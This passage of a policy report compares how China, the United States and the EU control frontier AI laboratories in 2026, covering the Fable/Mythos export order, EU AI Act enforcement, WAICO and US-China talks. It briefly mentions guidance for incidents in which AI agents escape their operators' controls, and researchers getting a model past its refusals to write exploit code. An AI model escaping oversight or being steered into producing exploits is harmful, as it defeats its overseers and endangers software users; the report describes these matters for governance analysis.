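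Unless a law provides otherwise, the company is liable only if it was at fault. Both of the scholars' drafts would be stricter on developers of the most powerful models. Judges should also consider whether a model is open or closed and how much control its developer still has. In intellectual property cases, a developer that denies infringement may have to show where its training data came from, and a court can draw an unfavourable conclusion if a company withholds important electronic evidence without good reason.

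Challenging the state is much harder. Chinese law lets people sue an agency over a specific decision, such as a fine, but they cannot ask a court to strike down a regulation. A company that is still adjusting its chatbot for the CAC has no formal refusal to challenge, and suing the regulator whose approval it needs would be risky. Decisions in security reviews of foreign investment are final by law, and the order against Manus seems to have followed that procedure. The first CASS draft would have made the results of AI security reviews final as well.

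### The case against the system, and the reply

Human rights researcher Yaqiu Wang argues more broadly in *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate* (2026) that experts may advise and citizens may complain online, but neither can put independent pressure on the government. Since 2012 the authorities have crushed independent campaign groups and imprisoned human rights lawyers. A worried parent or an unemployed illustrator has no free trade union or digital rights group to take up their complaint.

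Lao Dongyan, a law professor at Tsinghua, criticised facial recognition in the Beijing subway in 2019 and more recently warned that a proposed national internet ID would greatly extend the state's control. The authorities deleted her posts and suspended her account, and state media attacked her. Censors have also removed articles asking whether China was becoming an "AI island" cut off from foreign tools. Members of ethnic minorities can face greater risks. *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights* (Wang, 2026) cites an Australian study which found that the state was using language models in minority languages to deepen surveillance.

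Wang goes too far when she says that Chinese companies, unlike American ones, do not act independently. DeepSeek's founder dictated terms to state investors, and the commerce ministry consulted large companies before it proposed controls on their exports. Such companies have considerable influence over how officials regulate them. Her argument is much stronger for people without the backing of a company or ministry.

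Surveys show that many Chinese people like AI. In a KPMG survey of 47 countries, which Wang cites, 69 percent of respondents in China said that its benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 35 percent in the United States. Wang warns against taking this at face value because censors limit what people can read about AI. The figure may still reflect real experience with cheap and useful products. But someone can like a chatbot and still object to facial recognition on the subway. The question was about benefits and risks, not who should control AI, so the answers cannot show that people consent to the present arrangement.

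Defenders of the system argue that it is careful and adaptable. Yan Jun, a judge at the Beijing Internet Court, told People's Daily Online in January 2026 that trying to write perfect rules early in a technology's life was "unrealistic and potentially stifling". Zhang Yi, a member of China's top political advisory body, said in the same article that the country was building a legal framework with room for trial and error. In December 2025, Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at CASS, described such a framework as a "safety valve".

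The strongest form of this defence is that officials can respond to public concerns without waiting for years of lawsuits. They drafted rules on companion chatbots in December 2025 and brought them into force by the following July. Wang acknowledges that Beijing can move quickly against products it considers harmful, and that people can discuss scams and job losses fairly openly. A Chinese court has also ruled that a company could not dismiss a worker because AI had taken over his job.

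This answer is reasonable when a company causes the harm and the government wants to stop it. But when the state itself uses the technology, as in Lao's case, the same officials decide whether to hear the complaint and whether anyone else may read it.

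## How the United States and the European Union divide the same powers

American companies can release a frontier model without federal approval, but in June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models three days after their launch. The European Commission doesn't approve models in advance either, but since August 2026 it has been able to demand information about a model, examine it, take it off the European market and fine its maker.

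### Who decides in each place

| Decision | China | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| What to build | Companies, within the party's and State Council's plans | Companies; no federal licence | Companies, which must notify the Commission of very large models (AI Act, Article 52) |
| What to offer the public | The CAC, before launch (Interim Measures, Article 17) | Companies; federal testing is voluntary (executive order of 2 June 2026) | Companies, under the Commission's supervision (AI Act, Articles 53 and 55) |
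| Who owns the builder | Founders and investors; the NDRC can block foreign buyers (foreign investment security review) | Founders and investors; the president can block foreign buyers (Defense Production Act, section 721) | Founders and investors; national governments screen foreign buyers (national laws within an EU framework) |
| Who gets chips | Washington licenses American chips; Chinese officials can also hold up purchases, mostly by informal guidance | Companies buy freely at home; the Commerce Department licenses exports (Export Control Reform Act) | Companies buy freely, subject to American export rules |
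| Who may hold the weights | The developer, which must register some exports (Announcement 48; licences still a draft) | The developer, unless the Commerce Department requires an export licence (Export Control Reform Act) | The developer; the AI Act requires no licence |
| Who can stop a dangerous model | The company; the CAC for public services; governments in an emergency (Emergency Response Law) | The company; the Commerce Department, through export controls | The company; the Commission (AI Act, Article 93) |

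The three systems are most alike in the first and third rows. They differ most over releasing a model and stopping it afterwards, and US law on both is unsettled.

### The order against Fable and Mythos

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the same model with different safeguards. Fable was for the general public and refused most requests related to hacking, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of organisations that defend important software.

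On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says this included the company's foreign employees. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented, and the law firm Greenberg Traurig knew of no earlier case in which export control powers were used this way.

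Under American export law, giving a foreign national access to controlled technology can count as a "deemed export" to that person's country, even if it happens in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans.

The government acted after Amazon researchers got Fable to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and that every model Anthropic tested could produce the same exploit code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but if it is correct, the order kept foreigners from getting help from an American model that they could already get from a Chinese one.

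The administration blamed the company's behaviour as well as the model. A senior official told Fox Business (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*) that Anthropic had responded recklessly to the problem and lost the government's trust. Anthropic complied the same day but objected publicly. It said the government should be able to block unsafe models, but only through a transparent process set out in law.

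The government eased the order in two steps. On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let Anthropic provide Mythos to a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees. Reddie (2026) describes these organisations as major American firms and government agencies. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time. On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable was publicly available again the next day.

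By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases, though it also stopped more harmless coding requests. The company also promised government testers earlier access to important models, faster reports of misuse, and computing power for joint research. No law required these promises, but Anthropic had good reason to make them because the government had just switched off its product.

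The order went further than China's draft export controls, which would generally not restrict API access. It stopped foreigners from using Anthropic's models at all, even though the weights never left the company's control.

### Voluntary testing

Ten days before the Fable order, President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, that set up a voluntary testing system. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests to decide which models have strong enough hacking abilities to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and the developer and the government can choose those partners together.

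Section 3 of the executive order also says that nothing in that section authorises a compulsory licence for new models. The Commerce Department still required one for Fable, using separate powers under export law. A company that read only the executive order could easily have thought it was safe from what happened to Anthropic.

The White House said on 3 August that it had finished the testing framework, but Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that it had not disclosed the document, the tests or a starting date. The framework was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

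Officials have also put more pressure on companies than the word "voluntary" suggests. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reports that on the day Lutnick eased the Mythos controls, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a short list of government-approved partners. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that OpenAI had been asked to limit the release. OpenAI said such reviews were unsustainable. According to The Cairo Review, several AI executives now believe that officials expect early access to new models whether or not any rule requires it.

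The Commerce Department's AI testing centre, which examined Kimi K3 with its British counterpart in July, has become less visible. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) found in November that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials said the White House had asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its own offices. Critics fear political interference, though others think the connection could bring the centre more influence and money. The centre gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

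The centre, now called CAISSI, still helps write guidance. With the NSA and the US cybersecurity agency, it produced ten voluntary practices for incidents in which AI agents escape their operators' controls during training or testing. They include stopping the unwanted behaviour, confirming containment before work resumes and notifying the government, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. China's AI Safety Governance Framework gives laboratories similar advice, which is also voluntary.

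Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to maintain internal controls, appoint outside auditors and create board committees to oversee safety. Trump called the accord "morally binding", NDTV Profit reported in *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026), but it is voluntary and the government cannot enforce it in court. The safety commitments that Chinese companies signed in 2024 have the same limits. An outside auditor would still be better than a company assessing itself, if the auditor could see the test results and report bad ones.

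### Anthropic and the Department of War

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, now called the Department of War, shows how much an American laboratory can refuse the government. The company signed a $200 million contract with the department in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Secretary of War Pete Hegseth wanted contractors to accept all lawful uses, but Anthropic would not allow the department to use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons.

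In February 2026 the administration designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label that lets the department remove a supplier's products. Anthropic sued in San Francisco and Washington because the department had relied on two statutes.

One statute, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, is mainly about an adversary who might sabotage a system, according to PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026). In August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk under this statute was unlawful. She found that officials wanted to make a public example of Anthropic for criticising the government, as Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* reports.

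The other statute, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, covers "any person" who could disrupt or manipulate the technology. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under this law by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the risk depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The department could reasonably fear that Anthropic would alter Claude to stop it performing a lawful military task.

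Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as grounds for blacklisting the contractor. Her reading seems to better suit a law about hidden supply-chain threats, because the department knew about Anthropic's limits before it bought the product. The majority was more concerned with the practical risk of software failing during an operation, when a commander may care little whether the cause is a spy or a usage policy.

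The ruling lets the department remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors using it on defence work, but does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the government. The judges delayed the ruling's effect, and Anthropic said it was considering further review. The NSA, which is part of the Department of War, was reportedly using Anthropic's Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks in early June, well after the designation. The Cairo Review adds that Anthropic had engineers working inside the agency.

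### State laws and the next Congress

In the United States, state laws impose the most detailed binding duties. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026 to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risks. All covered developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The state can seek up to $1 million for a violation, but the law gives it no power to approve a model before release.

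New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act imposes similar duties but gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident.

Congress could override such state laws or build on them. Lau and colleagues report that in November Representative Lori Trahan was revising the proposed FRONTIER Act to override only state laws weaker than its own rules. The new version would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build their successors. A business group, the Leadership Now Project, wants the government to have the power to halt catastrophically risky models. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, which may help such proposals, but Trump could still veto them.

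### What the European Commission can do

The EU's AI Act sets duties for everyone who offers a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever they are based. The duties began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. Models that were on the market before August 2025 must comply by August 2027.

The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth of the threshold in California and in Announcement 48. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro has 104 billion active parameters, so the usual rule of thumb gives:

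10²⁵ ≈ 6 × 104 billion × training tokens

training tokens ≈ 16 trillion

That is only slightly more than DeepSeek used for V3 in 2024, so Moonshot probably passed the European threshold even though it almost certainly did not reach the Chinese one. If so, Moonshot would have two weeks to notify the Commission, and would have to test the model for systemic risks, reduce them, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Publishing the weights would not exempt it, because the Act's lighter rules for open-source models do not apply to systemic-risk models. Moonshot could argue that its model posed no such risk despite the computation used to train it, but the Commission could disagree.

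Suppose the Commission suspects that a company has not tested its model's hacking abilities properly. It can take four steps, and doesn't always have to take them in this order:

1. Under Article 91, it requests documents and information. It must state its purpose, set a deadline and warn of possible fines for false answers.
2. If the answers are insufficient, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts. It can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risk, especially after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. The company may have to provide access through an API or other technical means, including source code.
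3. Under Article 93, it can require the company to comply with its duties or reduce a serious risk. It can also restrict the model's availability on the European market, or order its withdrawal or recall.
4. Under Article 101, it can fine the company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The maximum fine is €15 million for companies with a turnover of up to €500 million, and 3 percent of turnover for larger ones. A company with a turnover of €10 billion can therefore be fined up to €300 million, while a start-up with a turnover of €100 million can be fined up to €15 million, or 15 percent of its turnover. The maximum is harsher for small companies relative to their size, although the Commission must set a proportionate fine.

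As of early December 2026, the Commission does not seem to have announced a fine, a market restriction or a compulsory evaluation under these powers. It may have sent requests for information, since it can do so without publicity. Four months is a short time for a European investigation, and many older models are still in their transition period.

The Commission also has less power over a model that stays outside its market. A contributor to ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* noted in June that even the EU's cybersecurity agency had only just been invited to use Mythos. An order to withdraw an open-weight model would not affect copies already downloaded, and a fine might be hard to collect from Moonshot if it had no European business to protect.

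### Does America leave its laboratories free?

The common view that China controls its laboratories while America leaves them free is fairly accurate for the release of ordinary chatbots. ByteDance needs the CAC's acceptance before it offers one to the Chinese public, while an American company can launch one at home without such approval. Another ChinaFile contributor calls the contrast "hands-on vs. hands-off", and adds that both countries are mostly regulating AI the way they regulated the internet.

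The events of 2026 fit the claim less well. The US government effectively withdrew two frontier models with a single letter, while the Chinese government is not publicly known to have ever withdrawn one because of its abilities. American laboratories have never needed permission to launch a model, but they cannot assume that the government will let them keep it running.

American companies usually have more ways to challenge the government than Chinese companies do. In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), for instance, a Chinese-owned company won the right to see the unclassified evidence against it and respond, although the Defense Production Act prevents courts from reviewing the president's decision to block a foreign takeover. China's security reviews are final, and the parties to the Manus sale had no comparable right to demand the evidence in court. The EU requires national governments to let companies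 challenge decisions to block a foreign investment.

The difference is smaller for export controls. Congress has exempted most decisions under the Export Control Reform Act from the usual court review of agency actions, though a company can still bring a constitutional claim. A Chinese company could in principle sue over a refused export licence, at some risk. Despite the advantages of the American legal system, Anthropic chose to negotiate over Fable. A lawsuit might have taken far longer than the 18 days it took to get the model back.

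The Commission's decisions get the fullest review. A company can challenge them in the EU's courts, which may cancel, reduce or increase a fine. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must share its preliminary findings with the company and let it respond.

None of the three governments is consistently open. The CAC publishes the names of the services that pass but not its tests or the reasons for delay. The White House has kept its testing framework secret. The public learned the scope of the Fable order from Anthropic and most details of its easing from a letter seen by reporters. The EU publishes its legal thresholds and penalties but keeps much of what companies submit confidential. Anthropic was able to publish its objection to the American order on the evening it arrived, whereas the public usually learns about Chinese regulators' private meetings from unnamed sources weeks later.

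Employees can also expose problems if the law protects them. The AI Act extends EU whistleblower protection to people who report breaches of it, and California protects some employees who report catastrophic risks. According to ChinaFile, the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences' draft law would cover a wider range of safety concerns and set a penalty of at least twelve months' wages for retaliation.

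A company's ability to refuse a government request depends on what the government can withhold. Anthropic refused the Department of War's terms and lost military business, but it kept its other customers and won one of its two cases. Meta refused to sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models in 2025 and could still sell its products there, though it had to obey the AI Act. Chinese founders have less reason to expect a refusal to remain a business dispute. Yaqiu Wang gives the example of Jack Ma, Alibaba's founder, who largely disappeared from public life for years after criticising financial regulators. A Chinese company might still refuse a request in private and reach a compromise, but at greater risk.

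### Are the two systems converging?

The Cairo Review argues that the US and Chinese governments are both coming to treat frontier laboratories as national assets without taking ownership of them. It calls the American approach "soft nationalization" and the Chinese one "state steering". In its account, the US government would first seek more information about models, then control over who may use them, and then priority access for defence and intelligence, with formal seizure as a last resort.

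There is good evidence for the early stages. The NSA classifies models by hacking ability, companies give the government early access, and for several days the Commerce Department decided which organisations could use Mythos. Trump has shown interest in public stakes in leading laboratories and has already taken one in the chipmaker Intel. Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft bill mentions "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" for superintelligence, although The Cairo Review treats this as contingency planning.

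China has been moving in a similar direction with export registration and limits on foreign ownership. But Chinese officials already had many ways to influence a laboratory, while American officials are inventing powers during disputes. This can make American officials slow to notice a danger and then abrupt in dealing with it. The Fable order was an example of such abruptness, since officials shut down a model for everyone over a flaw they later accepted Anthropic could fix with a better filter.

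Similar powers can also serve different aims. The CAC's filing tests mainly control what the public can read, and no American or European agency has a comparable role. Washington's interventions in 2026 mostly concerned hacking and military use. Companies' roles also differ. Amazon hosts Anthropic's models and reported the flaw that led to the order, so The Cairo Review suggests that cloud companies may become unofficial regulators. Alibaba and Tencent also rent out computing power, but neither is known to have prompted the Chinese state to shut down another company's model.

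Each side also has reasons to exaggerate the convergence. Chinese analysts can point to Anthropic's engineers at the NSA as proof that American laboratories are already part of the security state, while Americans can point to Chinese state investors and party committees. If either government acts on such a belief, it may tighten its own control and give the other more evidence. The Cairo Review also predicts that opaque American interventions will make Chinese open-weight models more attractive abroad.

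The EU does not fit this pattern well. It mostly regulates models from other countries, and the AI Act exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. The Commission wants companies to disclose and reduce risks, but it does not claim priority access to their models for European armies. The claim of convergence is therefore most convincing for American and Chinese control over exports and foreign access. If Congress passes something like Trahan's bill, which includes incident reports and audits, American rules on releasing models would move closer to the EU's than to China's.

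## China's talks with Washington and its proposals for international rules

China has founded an international AI organisation, mainly to help poorer countries get and use the technology. It has also agreed to talk with the United States about AI's dangers, and the talks have so far led to a channel for reporting incidents and a plan for more talks. Neither the organisation nor the talks give anyone abroad a say in what a Chinese laboratory builds or releases.

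### From a speech to an organisation

Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 called on states to respect each other's sovereignty and laws when they deal in AI. A longer document, the Global AI Governance Action Plan, followed in July 2025. Wang describes its 13 points as a call for a system centred on the United Nations, in which each country develops AI to suit its own conditions and poorer countries get help. The plan also calls for risk testing and for countries to share information about threats, but sets no limit on what any model may do.

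Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) at the same Shanghai conference where China released the plan. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026, with UN Secretary-General António Guterres present, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). More joined over the following weeks, and by 9 November foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun put the number of founding members at 38, Xinhua reported. The table shows the 37 named in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, published by SESEC, a European project on Chinese standards.

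| Region | Signed on 16 July | Joined later |
|---|---|---|
| Asia (including Russia) | China, Russia, Indonesia, Malaysia, Laos, Cambodia, Myanmar, Pakistan, Oman, Kazakhstan, Uzbekistan, Kyrgyzstan, Tajikistan | Vietnam, Brunei, Iran |
| Africa | Algeria, Senegal, Cameroon, Congo (Brazzaville), Ethiopia, Kenya, Zambia, Mozambique, Lesotho, South Africa | Togo, Sudan, Tanzania |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica |
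| Europe | Belarus, Serbia | Georgia |

The list includes Malaysia, where Chinese companies rent much of their overseas computing power. It does not include the United States, India, Japan or any member of the EU. According to a Chinese estimate cited by SESEC, the 37 countries have nearly half the world's land and people, though China accounts for a large part of both. China is the only one of them with a leading frontier laboratory.

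### What the agreement lets WAICO do

Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, goes through the agreement article by article. The agreement creates two organs, a Council that makes decisions and a Secretariat in Shanghai. The organisation may deal only with civilian AI. Its functions include matching countries that need AI with those that can supply it, training people, encouraging open-source development, and coordinating members' strategies, rules and technical standards. None of the functions he lists would let the organisation inspect a laboratory, test a model or forbid a release.

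The Council needs two-thirds of its members present to meet. It tries to reach consensus, and if that fails, a proposal needs two-thirds of the members present and voting. With 38 members, the smallest valid meeting has 26, and if everyone there voted, 18 votes would carry a decision, which is fewer than half of the full membership. (Magliveras puts the minimum for the original 29 members at 13 votes, but two-thirds of a 20-member meeting rounds up to 14.) Magliveras mentions no veto for China or anyone else, so Beijing would need allies to win a contested vote.

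The agreement takes effect after only three countries have ratified it. China's legislature did so on 6 November in a one-sentence decision, published by Xinhua, that contains no reservation. Guo said China was the first, so two more ratifications were then needed. Magliveras worries about what happens if few others follow. With three members, two would be enough for a valid meeting, and he points out that a single vote could then decide a question. That would happen only if the other country present abstained, but his broader concern is reasonable, because a body with so few members would hardly be international.

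Members pay annual contributions on a scale borrowed from the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for mail, which sorts countries into ten classes, plus an extra one for the poorest. WAICO may also earn money from projects and accept gifts from companies, individuals and outside governments, if the Council approves and the gift does not distort the organisation's work. For example, Alibaba could pay for a training programme in Kenya with the Council's approval. A country must give at least a year's notice before leaving.

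Magliveras thinks WAICO could one day adopt binding principles without a new treaty, and that UN bodies would find them hard to ignore. The agreement describes weaker functions, such as aligning policies and building consensus. Technical standards seem a likelier source of influence. A country that trains its engineers on Chinese models and buys them through WAICO may adopt Chinese test methods because they come with the product.

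### A body built around states

Guterres supported the founders' case when he said in Shanghai that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies", as reported in KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization*. Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, said that WAICO could become a leading institution in the field. A commentary in the Chinese state newspaper Economic Daily, *人工智能全球治理重在行动* (2026), argued that the rules lag far behind the technology and that developing countries have had too little part in writing them.

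The complaint about representation is fair. Zambia and Laos have no frontier laboratories and little influence over those that exist. The commerce ministry's promise of easier technology exports to WAICO members would give them a practical benefit. But Caixin Global's *China launches Shanghai-based AI governance body with 29 founding nations* (2026) notes that WAICO stands outside the UN system, which Beijing says should be at the centre. Magliveras partly blames the UN, whose dialogue and scientific panel on AI cannot make binding law.

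Yaqiu Wang objects that China's proposals protect governments better than people. The action plan covers privacy and data security but omits freedom of expression and access to information. She wrote in March, before the WAICO agreement existed, but WAICO's structure partly supports her case. Its Council may admit other states and intergovernmental organisations as observers, while SESEC's account mentions no such status for laboratories, universities or campaign groups.

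Wang also describes a chatbot in Uganda that developers built on Alibaba's Qwen-3. The China Media Project studied the chatbot and reported that it repeated Beijing's preferred accounts of China and softened criticism of Uganda's government. This example shows why a government might like a model that comes with political limits, even if its citizens have reason to dislike it. One chatbot is not enough to predict what WAICO will do.

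Her charge that Beijing avoids agreements it did not design is harder to assess. China stayed out of the Council of Europe's treaty on AI and human rights, and in 2024 it declined to endorse a statement on military AI in Seoul. But the United States and China both opted out of a similar declaration on military AI in early 2026, and Magliveras wrote in August that no country had yet ratified the European treaty.

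SESEC compares WAICO to the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of infrastructure projects abroad, and asks whether members will have a real choice of standards or end up with China's. Either way, WAICO is more likely to affect how countries such as Zambia use Chinese models than when developers such as Moonshot release them.

### The talks with Washington

The two governments first held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Asia Society says the talks did not last because the participants were mostly diplomats and White House staff, who had neither technical knowledge of frontier models nor authority over them. In November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. That was still the two countries' only concrete understanding on AI when Asia Society wrote in mid-2026.

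Trump and Xi revived the talks at their Beijing summit in May 2026. China listed an AI dialogue among the formal results, but Washington issued no matching statement. In an interview that ChinaFile quotes, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent did say that the "two AI superpowers are going to start talking". He wanted a protocol to keep powerful models away from non-state actors.

After another summit, the US government announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on 25 September, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The US said both sides had agreed to the name. China's statement a day later called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026), though Beijing said it valued Washington's use of the other term. The names may reflect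 different agendas, since "super intelligence" refers to the most powerful future systems, while a dialogue on AI in general leaves more room for complaints about chips. The next exchange was due by November, but it is unclear whether it took place.

The incident channel will be useful only if the person who answers can act on the report. If American investigators traced an attack on a hospital to an AI agent running on a copy of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the foreign ministry could take the call, but CNCERT, the emergency response team, would be better at analysing the attack. If the operator was in China, the police would have to find them. Moonshot could explain how the model works but could not switch off the copy.

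### Who could speak for China

The foreign and commerce ministries usually deal with foreign governments, but neither could commit the whole Chinese system to a deal. The foreign ministry cannot give orders to other agencies, and the commerce ministry, though it administers export controls, cannot bind the security services or the army.

Asia Society points to more senior officials who could. Cai Qi, who runs Xi's office and sits on the Politburo Standing Committee, also has posts in the party commissions for national security and cyberspace, so warnings from the CAC can reach the top leadership through him. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang oversees science and planning. Another vice premier, He Lifeng, handles trade negotiations with the United States. He Lifeng is a natural counterpart to Bessent because the AI dialogue grew out of the trade talks Bessent leads, although He Lifeng's portfolio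 is finance and commerce.

None of these men can judge whether a model is dangerous. Some institutes in the China AI Safety and Development Association can test models, but they have no authority to negotiate. Asia Society suggests watching for Zeng Yi, the head of the Beijing safety institute, because his presence in a delegation would show that Beijing wanted a technical discussion. Including the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, another member of the association, would be awkward because Washington put it on a trade blacklist in 2025.

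A Chinese promise to hold back a frontier model would therefore probably need the approval of Xi and the Standing Committee, whichever official announced it. The United States has a similar gap between expertise and authority. Its main civilian testing centre has the expertise but cannot license or block a model, while the Treasury has political backing but few staff working on AI.

Asia Society thinks biological, nuclear and radiological dangers may be the easiest subject to start with, because neither government wants such knowledge to spread to third parties. American nuclear laboratories have already tested Anthropic's models in classified settings and helped develop filters for dangerous questions, and other developers are learning the method. A contributor to ChinaFile suggests that the two countries could agree to screen orders for synthetic DNA. Each government could check its own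 suppliers without opening its AI laboratories to inspection. Hacking is more urgent but harder to discuss, because each side suspects the other of it.

### Whether to slow down, and within what lead

A more ambitious idea is for both countries to slow the development of frontier models. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that if democracies slowed down by more than their lead over China, projects linked to the Communist Party would overtake them. He therefore wanted to keep the lead "as large as possible". According to the news agency ANI, he also called for global cooperation.

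His limit can be put as a simple calculation. Count each country's present speed of progress as 1:

months until the lead is gone = lead in months ÷ (Chinese speed − American speed)

With a seven-month lead, American laboratories could run at half speed for 14 months before Chinese laboratories caught up, or stop completely for seven. The lead might be as short as four months or as long as 14, which would allow between eight and 28 months at half speed. Chinese laboratories might also slow down if they had fewer new American models to learn from. If they slowed to 80% of their normal speed, American laboratories with a seven-month lead could run at half speed for about 23 months.

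One ChinaFile contributor gives a reason to expect such a slowdown. The contributor argues that Chinese laboratories still take their idea of the frontier from Silicon Valley, and that all of them turned to coding after Anthropic treated it as the key to self-improving AI. They also distil some abilities from American models. Nobody has shown how much of their progress depends on this, so the 0.8 is only an illustration.

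Qian replies that nobody seems to know how large a lead would be enough. When she visited Washington, several people told her that tighter controls on chips and distillation would make the United States more comfortable with slowing down, but none had a clear answer when she asked how far ahead was far enough. She concludes that the real answer is always "the larger, the better", so the need to get ahead can always be used to argue against regulating the pace of development.

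She traces this to exaggerated ideas of China's strengths:

- On talent, she cites research showing that of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. Pay at Chinese laboratories is roughly an eighth of the American level.
- China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and power cannot replace missing chips.
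- Chinese text makes up only about 1.1 percent of the web, so laboratories in both countries begin their training on much the same, mostly Western, material.

In her view, none of these would let China use an American slowdown to take a consequential lead.

Qian's point about the missing number is persuasive. Amodei's rule allows some slowing with today's lead, so it gives no reason to wait for a bigger one. Her evidence about a long slowdown is less complete. Chinese chip production could improve in two years, and a laboratory that automated much of its research could close a gap faster than past trends suggest. Both possibilities are reasons to set a limit in advance and measure the gap during the slowdown.

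### How the argument looks from China

Chinese official statements tend to respond to rapid AI progress by calling for faster governance. The Economic Daily commentary says that cooperation on AI rules cannot wait or go slowly, but it does not call for slower AI development. Xi took the same position in July when he spoke about loss of control.

Some Chinese scientists have gone further, including Zhang Ya-Qin and Andrew Yao, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. Both have signed international statements on red lines. Unlike a general slowdown, a ban on a particular ability applies no matter who is ahead. Among Chinese companies, Zhipu came closest to accepting a stop when it signed the safety commitments at the Seoul summit in 2024. MiniMax and 01.ai signed later. The commitments can require a company to halt work on its own model, but they don't address a rival's pace.

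It would be hard to persuade Beijing to join a slowdown, because China would remain behind for as long as it lasted. Amodei's plan would be even harder to accept because it combines restraint with stronger efforts to hold China back. Xi would have little reason to help preserve a lead that Washington says it wants to widen. An American negotiator could argue that a dangerous model would threaten both countries, or offer more chips in return. But more chips would shorten the lead that is supposed to make slowing down safe. Critics quoted in ChinaFile already expect Beijing to use any talks to complain about export controls.

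### What each side would have to check

An agreement would also need a way to catch cheating, and the difficulty depends on what the two sides promise.

| Promise | What an inspector would need | How a laboratory could get round it |
|---|---|---|
| No training above a set amount of computation | Counts of chips, electricity records and logs of long training runs | Undeclared or rented chips; distillation; more efficient methods |
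| No release of models above a set level of ability | Tests of the finished model before release | Using the model only inside the company |
| No models with certain abilities | Access to unreleased models and private test results | Showing the inspector a weaker version |
| Less use of AI to do AI research | Records of what engineers and software agents do each day | Describing the work as ordinary programming |

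The first promise is the easiest to check, because large data centres are hard to hide. But a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP would restrain American companies while letting Chinese laboratories carry on as before. As of October, the largest published Chinese model had used about a fifth of that amount, while Epoch AI roughly estimates that Grok 4, an American model from 2025, used five times the limit. A limit low enough to restrain Chinese laboratories would force American companies to train smaller models than they did in 2025. It would also be harder to enforce, since 2,000 H100s could train a model like DeepSeek V3 in about seven weeks.

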